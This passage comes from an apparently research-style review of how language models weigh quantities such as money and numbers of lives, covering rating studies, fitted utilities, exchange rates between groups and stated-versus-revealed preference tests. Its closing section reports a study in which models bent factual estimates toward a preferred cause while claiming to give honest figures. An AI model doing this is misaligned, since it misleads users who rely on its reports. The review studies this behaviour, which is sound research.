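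The list made it possible to compare amounts, but it also changed the answer format, and a request for 40 numbers could by itself encourage a model to spread them out. Marks and Vollberg therefore treat the condition with earlier answers, which kept the one-question format, as better evidence that comparison matters. They found the same progression in a second study, about share prices that moved by 0.2 to 12 percent, where the exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for one price move alone, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier answers in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 in a list.

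### Choices between gambles and sure sums

In the choice task, a model might decide between a sure £1 and a 50 percent chance of £3. The gamble's expected value, the probability of the prize multiplied by its size, is £1.50, so a model that maximises expected value takes the gamble. Other trials offered a possible win against a possible loss, or a sure loss against a risky one. The table lists each model's choices beside its exponents from the separate ratings.

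| Model | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took it when lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
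| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

Five models followed expected value closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did so less reliably, GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the bad gambles, and Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles, good or bad. When the two options had equal expected value, every model except GPT-4o mini usually chose the sure one.

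GPT-5 nano's choices can't have come from the values in its separate ratings. With an exponent of 0.16, a 50 percent chance of a prize is worth as much as a sure £1 only when the prize reaches 2^(1/0.16), or about £76. No gamble in the study offered more than 60 times the sure sum. A model that chose by those ratings would therefore have refused every gamble that offered only a possible gain, but GPT-5 nano took nearly all of the good ones.

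Models' ratings and choices may differ because a choice always shows at least two outcomes. The same model's ratings also became proportional when it saw the amounts together, so Marks and Vollberg caution against concluding that models feel one way and act another. Each model's own ratings also did not reliably predict its choices better than the sums of money did. Gambles with stated odds are a standard textbook exercise, so a model may recognise the calculation without having any general tendency to weigh amounts. For the same reason, its choices between numbers of victims could look proportional while its separate ratings of disasters stay flat.

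### Ratings before post-training

Marks and Vollberg gave the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, an unfinished first-person sentence rating a win of a certain amount, and the model supplied the rating. Its ratings had an exponent of about 0.07, so a sixtyfold larger sum raised the rating by only a third. Post-training cannot have caused this insensitivity in a base model, so its pretraining text is the obvious candidate. The result fits the prediction that a base model will be about as insensitive to quantities as the people whose writing it continues.

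The result is preliminary. The prompt used older wording that did not state the odds, and the provider withdrew the model before Marks and Vollberg could repeat the test. They had no post-trained version of the same model for comparison, so they can't say whether post-training would have raised or lowered the exponent. A flat rating also may not reflect how people value money, because a base model with no information about the range of prizes may just produce a number that often follows that kind of sentence.

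### Two explanations for the effect of comparison

An early, informal test of GPT-3.5, which once powered ChatGPT, showed a similar contrast in advice about spending. A blogger asked what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that cost each affected employee one day of work a week. In separate chats, the advised spending stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25 percent of staff. Asking the model to explain its reasoning did not change this. The model also gave nearly the same answers when the problem stopped affected employees from working at all as when it cost them one day a week. But when the blogger put all the questions in one chat, starting with the smallest share of staff, the advised spending kept rising.

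On one reading, models have learned that twice as much is worth twice as much, but cannot apply this rule to a single amount because they have no reference point for what rating a typical amount should get. A second amount would provide one. Psychologists explain the same shift in people in a similar way.

The other explanation is that seeing several numbers together merely prompts a model to give ratings that fit those numbers and one another, whatever the numbers measure. The blogger leaned toward this explanation of GPT-3.5's behaviour.

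Marks and Vollberg's data rule out only the simplest version of the second reading, that models just keep their ratings in the right order. Half of the 20 sums were £2 or less, so a model that spaced its ratings evenly by rank would have put £2 about halfway up the scale, at 25. Kimi's fitted rating for £2 in the list was about 9, which shows that it was responding to the size of the sums. GPT-5 nano's tendency to repeat the pound amount supports the second reading, since copying a number gives an exponent of exactly 1 without any judgment of value. But copying could also be the simplest way to apply a proportional rule.

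Several experiments could separate the two:

- Researchers could mix units in the list. A model that copies numbers would rate 50p far above £2, while one with a proportional rule would give £2 four times the rating of 50p.
- They could vary a number that should not matter, such as the serial number on a lottery ticket, and keep the prize fixed. Ratings that rise with the serial number would be a sign of matching rather than valuing.
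- They could insert invented earlier answers in which a tenfold increase only doubles the rating. A model that wants to be consistent would continue the pattern, and a model with a firm proportional rule would break from it or point out the problem.
- They could give a reference point and ask about one case in each chat, on a scale with no maximum. If saving 40 people scores 10, then saving 2,000 should score 500, a number that appears nowhere in the prompt.

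The last of these also matters in practice. If models have learned the rule and lack only a reference point, a user can get proportional advice by supplying one. If they are only staying consistent with their earlier answers, a poor first answer will distort every later one.

### Willingness to pay for cleaner water

Economists have also run a scope test on models using an environmental good, as the original bird study did. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, adapted a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Six models advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a clean-up funded by a set tax each year for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and each answer came from a separate prompt in which the model could reason freely. The researchers estimated the tax at which support would fall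 to half.

The clean-up covered the home watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole region, which contains the home and is roughly 25 times as large as either watershed. Alexander and Kling count a model as passing if it values the region at least as highly as the home watershed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison the researchers could score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. The table shows estimates for a household earning $75,000 and a one-level improvement on the survey's six-level scale. The elasticities compare the region with the home watershed.

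| Source of the valuation | Home watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | $3,156 | $936 | $2,524 | −0.07 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $165 | $300 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed with elasticities close to zero. Their elasticities for the study's two other improvements ranged from −0.04 to 0.12. Differences this small are often within the margin of error, and the human averages cover watersheds of various sizes. A household has good reason to care most about its own river and can't pay 25 times as much for the region. But Sonnet 5 valued one distant watershed at $462, and adding all the rest of the region to the home watershed raised its valuation by only $308. Terra's figures and the human ones have the same problem.

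These results answer one objection to Raiyan's experiments, that most prompts told the model to respond as a person would. Alexander and Kling cast the model as an adviser. They argue that an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made an error, even if a survey respondent might have an excuse. Sonnet 5 and Terra avoided that error, but their answers still changed about as little with quantity as those of the shoppers in Atlanta.

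Models still respond to some numbers when the prompts are separate. When the household's income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, the estimates for Sonnet 5 and Terra rose at least in proportion, with income elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. Income is a direct guide to what a household can afford, but models have no such familiar guide to what a larger region is worth. Alexander and Kling suggest that a model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. They add that models may have learned from the economics literature which answers pass scope tests.

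Two smaller models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year. But when the researchers asked for the most that a higher-income household should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. An elasticity estimated from only one format would not describe that model well.

### Animals and human lives

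For animals, the nearest thing to a scope test is the scope sensitivity criterion from the study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* lists scores on it, out of 1, of 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.44 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.61 for GPT-5 mini and 0.64 for Grok 4 Fast. The same models scored at least 0.92 on avoiding prejudice between kinds of animal. In a discussion of Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, as the benchmark was previously called, its developers report that models can score nearly 100 percent overall when they see the marking criteria. Models can evidently produce the reasoning the markers want, but often don't unless prompted. The pass-or-fail marks don't measure whether a model's concern is proportionate to the number of animals, and no one varies that number systematically.

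In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drive simulated tractors and decide whether to spend fuel to avoid an animal. Each decision concerned a single animal, so the study measures willingness to spend fuel to prevent harm, but not whether that willingness grows with the number of animals. Putting one, five or fifty animals in the tractor's path would test for scope neglect.

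No published study appears to have asked models to rate or price saving different numbers of human lives, one number at a time, on a scale without a maximum. A study could easily adapt Marks and Vollberg's three conditions by replacing prizes of 20p to £12 with programmes that save from one person to a million. It would be much more reasonable to expect responses to be proportional to the number of lives saved than to expect the pleasure of winning small sums to be proportional to the amount. Cost is no obstacle, since model access for both of their studies came to about $70.

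## Forced choices between numbers of lives

Many more experiments make a model choose between two groups of people than ask it to rate or price a number of lives. A choice is a joint evaluation, and a single answer shows only which group the model prefers. Some researchers combine thousands of answers to estimate how much more a model values one group than another, but their estimates depend on assumptions about why a model's answers vary.

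### Whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine was an online experiment about a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident and must hit one of two groups. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The groups differed in size, age, gender, species, social status and other respects. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put similar dilemmas to 52 language models. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", usually for 10,000 or 50,000 randomly generated scenarios.

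For each factor they report an average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of sparing a group when that factor changes. For the size of the group, it is

effect of number = P(spare the larger group) − P(spare the smaller group)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so an effect of 0.6 means the model spares the larger group 80 percent of the time. An effect of 1 means it always does, and a negative effect means it usually spares the smaller group.

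| Who chose | Effect of number | Implied rate of sparing the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 to 0.7 | 80–85% |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | above 90% |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70–90% |
| Most Llama models | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | 35% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |

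The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced all of them. Most of them passed the test of direction. The measure compares a larger group with a smaller one regardless of the size of the difference, so it does not estimate the effect of each extra person and cannot show whether a model weighs lives in proportion to their number.

GPT-4's preferences were also stronger than people's on gender (0.4 against 0.1) and on whether pedestrians were crossing legally (0.6 against 0.3), so its higher score on numbers of lives does not show that it gave numbers special weight, either. The human figures average over millions of people who disagree, while a single model's answers are mostly consistent. That difference alone would make the model's effects larger.

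*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 newer and older model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. It measured how strongly nine factors affected each model's choices and calculated the distance D between those nine effects and the human ones. D shrinks with model size S roughly as S^−0.10, so a model with ten times the parameters has a D about 21 percent smaller. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human results, especially the small ones.

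Matching people's choices is different from weighing lives in proportion to their number. If the human effect of number is 0.6, a model that always spares the larger group is 0.4 away from it, as far as a model with an effect of 0.2, which spares the larger group only 60 percent of the time. A model can therefore move closer to people by giving less weight to numbers. It can also move closer by changing how it judges age or social status, without changing how it treats numbers. So the trend does not confirm the optimists' prediction that larger models will be more sensitive to scope. Takemoto also preferred post-trained models, because base models often fail to answer such prompts properly, so the results do not show which stage of training brings models closer to people.

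### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much a model values different outcomes. Their prompt described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as an answer. In the part about lives, an outcome might be that a certain number of people from one country are saved from a terminal illness. They generally asked each question ten times and with the outcomes in both orders, then calculated how often the model chose each one. An algorithm picked further pairs to compare, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

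The next step turns these proportions into utilities. The researchers assume that outcome i has an average utility μi, and that its utility varies around this average from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of σi. The probability that the model prefers i to j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

The function Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that best reproduce the model's choices.

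For each group of people, the researchers then fit a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The slope a measures how fast utility rises with the number of people. Since ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal.

Suppose, with invented coefficients, that a is 0.5 for people from both country A and country B, while b is 0 for A and 1.15 for B. Saving one person from B has a utility of 1.15. Saving N people from A has the same utility when 0.5 × ln N = 1.15, so N is e^2.3, or about 10. The exchange rate is about ten people from A for one from B.

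The choices behind this ten-to-one rate could be fairly mild, even though it sounds like an extreme prejudice. If every σ is 1, a model with these utilities would save one person from B rather than one from A about 79 percent of the time. The exchange rate depends as much on the slope as on the gap between the countries. With a slope of 1 for both, the same gap gives a rate of about 3. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of people. Lowering B's slope to 0.4 leaves one person from B worth ten from A, but makes 100 people from B worth only about 400 from A, or four to one.

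Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest models almost never preferred outcome A to B, B to C and C to A. A model can be consistent in this way and still show scope neglect, since someone can consistently value 200,000 birds only 1.1 times as much as 2,000.

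More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across developers. The researchers suspect this is because the models share much of their pretraining text. If they are right, the mix of charity letters, news and economics in that text could affect many models in similar ways. But developers also use similar post-training methods, and the study did not vary the text or the methods to test which was responsible.

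### What a logarithmic curve implies

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. Going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step saves 90 more people and the second 900. If utility were proportional to the number of lives, the second step would add ten times as much as the first.

The curve does not determine a scope elasticity, because the fitted utilities have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them would leave every predicted choice the same but change the ratios between them, and elasticity depends on those ratios. The most obvious zero point is saving nobody, but the curve cannot be used there because ln 0 is minus infinity. One simple fix is to use ln(1 + N), which is 0 when N is 0. Its elasticity is 0.28 between 10 and 100 lives and 0.18 between 100 and 1,000, both somewhat below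 the estimate of 0.32 for people's response to deaths in war.

Gambles show what this would mean for advice. Suppose a model can save 10 people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving N people and otherwise save nobody. If its utility is ln(1 + N) and it maximises expected utility, it is indifferent when

0.5 × ln(1 + N) = ln(11)

This gives 1 + N = 11² = 121, so N is 120. Proportional weighting gives 0.5 × N = 10, so N is 20. The gap between the two values of N grows quickly as the number of lives at stake increases.

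| Saved for certain | N needed with logarithmic utility | N needed with proportional weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 200 |

A model with the logarithmic utility would choose saving 100 people for certain over a 50 percent chance of saving 10,000, and would therefore save 4,900 fewer people on average.

Current models probably would not choose this way. Mazeika and colleagues did find that as models become more capable, the utility they assign to a gamble comes closer to the average utility of its possible results. This supports using fitted utilities to predict choices about gambles, but their examples involve money and elections, and they report no separate result for gambles with lives. In Marks and Vollberg's gambles for small sums of money, several models followed expected value closely even though their separate ratings were nearly flat.

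### Do the data support the curve?

Mazeika and colleagues chose a logarithmic curve and then checked how well it fitted. They report that the fit is often very good and illustrate it with GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing. They left groups with a mean squared error above 0.05 out of the exchange rates. One of the authors later argued that little accuracy is lost, because the curves fit well and the analysis excludes those that don't. But this means the published rates come only from groups that the curve fitted well. The researchers also don't report whether another shape, such as a power law, would have fitted just as well.

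Even a perfect fit would not establish that a model's utility is logarithmic, because the formula infers the distance between two utilities from how often the model's answers vary. Suppose a model picks 110 lives over 100 as often as it picks 11 over 10. If the noise is the same for every outcome, the formula must put the same distance between the outcomes in each pair, which produces a logarithmic curve. But a model that values lives in proportion to their number could make almost the same choices if it were less precise about large numbers. The table compares a model with utility ln N and a constant σ of 0.2 to a model with utility N and a σ of N/5.

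| Larger number divided by smaller | Picks the larger: logarithmic utility, constant noise | Picks the larger: proportional utility, growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% |

These two models would be very hard to tell apart from their choices between sure outcomes. The method used by Mazeika and colleagues allows a different σ for each outcome, so it permits both descriptions. A logarithmic fit may therefore arise because a model confuses similar numbers rather than because it gives little weight to additional lives. Researchers would need gambles, prices or budgets to distinguish these explanations.

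### Fitted utilities from 2026

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven newer models before testing whether the preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They used outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given religion, 60 people from a given country or 60 giant pandas. Within each religion, country or species, utility almost always rose with the number saved. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.9998, where 1 is perfect order. This is strong evidence that the models pass the test of direction, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether utility rises in proportion to the number saved.

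The study also lists the three highest and three lowest utilities for each model and set of outcomes. A few of these entries show the same kind of life at two different numbers.

| Model | Other outcomes in the set | Smaller number | Larger number | Rise per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Animals | 2 humans: 1.82 | 60 humans: 2.36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Animals | 2 humans: 2.27 | 60 humans: 2.91 | 0.43 |
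| GLM-5.1 | People of other religions | 1 Buddhist: −2.18 | 1,000 Buddhists: 2.06 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | People of other religions | 1 Christian: −2.57 | 1,000 Christians: 2.49 | 1.69 |

GLM and DeepSeek may not be about four times as sensitive to numbers as Kimi and Qwen, because Kimi's utilities also covered a wide range when all the outcomes concerned religions. Kimi's three highest outcomes in that set each saved 1,000 people and had utilities above 2, while its three lowest each saved one person and had utilities below −2.

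The difference comes mostly from the other outcomes in the set. Zhou and Ackerman fitted each set separately and centred its utilities on zero. When every outcome involves people, the outcomes differ mainly in the number saved, so those differences spread across the whole scale. When the set includes jellyfish and cockroaches, the differences between species take up most of the scale, which leaves 2 humans and 60 humans close together near the top. The slope of the curve is therefore not a fixed trait of the model, and slopes from different sets can't be compared.

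Results from Qwen3.6 Plus also allow a rough check of the logarithmic shape. The model's utilities were −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for sixty. Going from one to two added 0.36, and going from two to sixty added only 0.19. On a logarithmic curve, the second step would be about five times as large as the first. Outcomes at the very bottom of a ranking lose nearly every comparison, which makes their utilities hard to estimate, so this single case can't refute the curve. It does show that a model can put numbers in perfect order without following a logarithm.

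### Disputes over order and wording

Many models favour the option labelled A, or the one labelled B, whatever it contains. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this pattern reflects indifference between the options when a model is forced to choose. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked option A even after the two were swapped. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers average the two orders, so that always picking A counts as a 50–50 preference. This averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

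The argument is convincing for cars but less so for lives. A model that objects to ranking nationalities might answer A to every such question. Averaging would then make it look indifferent between ten Americans and one Japanese person, when it had declined to compare them. Such answers would also flatten the fitted curves, and a flatter curve turns any remaining gap between two countries into a larger exchange rate.

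Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording matters by comparing seven languages, changing the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and inserting the question into long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. However, exchange rates can still change a great deal, because small differences in utility become large ratios. In the example of countries A and B, reducing the gap from 1.15 to 0.35 lowers the exchange rate from ten to two. That change of 0.8 is small compared with the range of the study's utilities, most of which lie between about −3 and 3.

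A critic who reran the released code found that the order of the options had a large effect. In one order, GPT-4o mini preferred receiving $30 to saving a stranger from a terminal illness 68 percent of the time, and in the other order it practically always saved the stranger. When the critic asked it to explain why it chose the money, it treated the options as two pieces of news and gave no indication that the stranger would die. The critic then rewrote the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved. This made the preferences between religions and between nationalities much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though the exchange rates still weren't exactly one to one.

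One of the study's authors replied that the model always saved the stranger when given the same prompt, and that sums of money had ranked near the bottom in that experiment anyway. The author also reported that the team got very similar results with several phrasings, but that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. The published rates therefore describe a model's immediate answers to one type of question, and are poor evidence of what it would recommend after thinking about a real decision.

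### Equal treatment and sensitivity to number

An exchange rate of 1 means that a model treats two groups alike, not that it gives much weight to how many people are in them. A model that assigned the same value to saving one person or a million, from any country, would be impartial but would neglect numbers completely. A model that valued each Japanese life at ten American lives would be prejudiced, but its scope elasticity would still be 1 if it valued saving 200 Americans twice as much as saving 100.

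In the fitted curves, b captures most of the favouritism and the slope, a, captures the response to numbers. The exchange rate depends on both, and equals e^((gap in b) / a) when both groups have the same slope. With a gap of 1.15, raising the slope from 0.5 to 5 would lower the rate from ten to about 1.3 without changing b.

This makes the author's report about reasoning hard to interpret. Reasoning may have made the models less partial to certain nationalities. It may also have led them to notice that 600 is more than 500 and choose accordingly, which would raise the slope. The second possibility would support the optimists, since it would mean that models know the rule of counting lives but need to reason before they apply it. Comparing a and b with and without reasoning would help distinguish these effects, provided that the set of outcomes stayed the same.

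If GPT-4o were indifferent between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, that extreme exchange rate would mean that nationality offset a tenfold difference in lives. In the rankings by Zhou and Ackerman, however, the number of lives mostly mattered more than nationality. For all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes in the set of countries each saved 60 people, and the three lowest each saved one. Nationality seemed to matter more among outcomes with equal numbers. Poorer countries such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh often appeared at the top, and Russia and Saudi Arabia often appeared at the bottom.

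### When a prompt states the consequences

Other choice experiments keep the numbers fixed and vary how clearly a prompt describes the stakes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers made one of three changes to each dilemma where it made sense: they spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, with phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. They then measured how much the probability of breaking the rule changed.

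All three details made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the consequences had the largest effect. In dilemmas about killing, it raised the probability of breaking the rule by about 10 points, compared with 5 for vivid suffering and 4 for family. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the opposite order, with increases of 8 points for consequences, 11 for suffering and 12 for family. Respondents were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have weakened the effect of consequences.

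In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, a few models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it when the prompt stated the harm that a ban would prevent. People moved moderately towards the ban. Sauter and Schirmer describe these models as treating consequences as "absolute overrides". But some GPT and Claude models also reversed completely on the same dilemma when the prompt mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety, so the models may be responding strongly to any stated reason.

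The stronger average response to consequences fits the view that a model is a mixture of writers. A phrase about preventing greater loss of life sounds like a writer who judges actions by their results, and a model that continues in that voice will tend to break the rule. This is some evidence that models can use the critique's way of thinking when a prompt calls for it, but it is not evidence of scope sensitivity, because the researchers held the number of people and the main outcome constant across versions. A model might respond to "greater loss of life" in the same way whether it meant three deaths or three thousand. Replacing the phrase with specific numbers would show whether the response grows with the size of the loss.

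Allowing two of the models to reason made little difference. The effect of stating consequences rose from 5.3 to 6.2 points in GPT-5.1 and fell from 17.5 to 11.6 in Qwen3-8B. Reasoning reportedly had a much larger effect on exchange rates, perhaps because those questions involved comparing two numbers, whereas these dilemmas involved a conflict between a rule and a benefit that counting cannot resolve.

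## Whether stated principles and measured preferences carry over to behaviour

Models nearly always recognised the identifiable victim effect when Raiyan asked them about it, but they had not corrected for it in their donations. Jose and Stastny's documents likewise changed what a model endorsed without changing how it later behaved. A model's statement that more lives matter more is therefore weak evidence about its choices. Its questionnaire choices may also be weak evidence about how it does other work, since a model that always ranks saving 1,000 people above saving one might ignore the difference there. Several studies test either whether statements predict choices or whether questionnaire choices predict other behaviour, but few vary the number of lives.

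### One life for five

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares general questions with matching scenarios. One general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenario, an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and strikes another person, and the model is asked what the car should do. In a second version, swerving would kill two people. The full set has 23 general questions, on subjects from moral dilemmas to investment risk. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

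They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model favours a principle. They then measured how far that frequency moved once there was a concrete scenario:

D = |P(principle, given the scenario) − P(principle)|

A model that endorses the sacrifice in 90 percent of the wordings but swerves in only 40 percent of the scenarios has a D of 0.5. The average D across all questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. On the moral questions, it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini.

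Chance accounts for part of this, because D is never negative, so random differences can't cancel out. If a model had a 50% chance of following a principle in both conditions, and researchers asked it ten times in each, D would still average about 0.18.

The questions about the car are also an imperfect test of consistency. Someone can think it acceptable to sacrifice one person for five without thinking it required, and so approve of swerving in general but choose not to swerve. Approving of one death to save five also doesn't commit anyone to accepting two deaths to save five. A model that swerved when one person would die but not when two would die would be departing from a strictly utilitarian principle, since five is still more than two, but it would be responding to the numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest that changing the numbers in this way can push a model past a threshold at which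 it switches principles. But a model with the Atlanta shoppers' elasticity of 0.02 could approve of the sacrifice and swerve both times, with a D of zero. The gap between statement and choice is therefore a poor measure of how much weight a model gives to each additional life.

The researchers started a new session for every prompt because models that had just stated a principle tended to make later choices fit it. For the same reason, a user who first asks an assistant whether numbers should matter and then describes a charity may get advice that takes more account of numbers than a user who only describes the charity would.

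### When a model can answer "it depends"

Gu and colleagues allowed only two answers to each question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on that restriction. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and protection, which earlier researchers had drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values matters more. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values, and ranked the values by how often the models chose the actions that served them. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings.

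When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and ranked the values without counting those answers. The correlation rose for most models, and Llama's reached about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

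The reason is that neutral answers were very common. They made up 48 to 100 percent of each model's answers to the abstract questions. Dropping them there leaves only the preferences a model expresses firmly, which its choices are more likely to follow. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, leaving too few choices for a meaningful ranking. Depending on how neutral answers are treated, the gap can therefore look large, look small or be impossible to measure. More capable models showed closer agreement when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but not when both tasks forced a choice.

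None of the 16 values concerns the number of people affected, and a test of numbers would have to treat neutral answers differently. Suppose researchers ask a model 100 times to compare saving 100 people with saving 110, and it answers "equal" 90 times and picks the larger group ten times. If they drop the neutral answers, the model appears to prefer the larger group every time. But "equal" is the answer to expect from a model with scope neglect, so it belongs in the results. "It depends" needs a separate count, because it may be a sensible request for more information. When Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to models' choices, they credited each option with half a vote whenever a model gave no usable answer, which treats a refusal to compare lives as indifference between them.

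Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated rankings better by putting each model's ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, many moved further away, and the Claude models consistently did worse. A list of 16 priorities is harder to apply than the single rule that more lives matter more, so this result doesn't show that an instruction to count lives would fail. In Raiyan's experiments, an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar removed the preference for a described child.

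### Reasons before and after a choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, found that the reasons a model gives for a choice depend on whether it gives them before or after deciding. A model's statement that it chose the larger group because more people would live may therefore not be direct evidence that it counted. They wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car, with one to five people in each group, varied the people's age, gender, fitness and social status, and tested more than fifty models. In half of the experiment the model reasoned step by step and then decided, and in the other half it decided first and explained afterwards.

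Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years left. The other eight are deontological, appealing to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Reasons written before a choice tended to appeal to duties, while those written afterwards tended to appeal to outcomes.

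Consequentialist reasons do not always involve counting lives. They also include saving the strong and rewarding past contributions to society, which could partly explain the shift after a choice. The comparison between equal and unequal groups is more relevant to numbers. Every model used more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were the same size, and the difference was greater in more capable models. The models' reasons evidently refer to the numbers when the numbers differ.

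A model can cite the number of lives saved without having based its choice on it. Suppose a model must save either five girls or one elderly man, and saves the girls. It may have chosen them because they are young, because they are female or because there are five of them. Any explanation it writes afterwards has to fit the choice, and "this saves more lives" fits whatever the reason was. To find out whether the numbers mattered, researchers would have to change only the numbers. If the model would also save one girl over five elderly men, then age or sex outweighed the numbers. If it switches to the five men, the numbers mattered, even if its explanation had been about protecting children. Raiyan's models had to state their donations before explaining them, so their explanations are also weak evidence of what determined the amounts.

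Reasons that a model writes before choosing can at least influence the choice, but they can also hide what drove it. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. When an answer below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeating that it was giving its honest estimate. Across all the questions, estimates from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for GPT-5.6 and the 50 percent expected from an unbiased model. Qwen models often wrote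 in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

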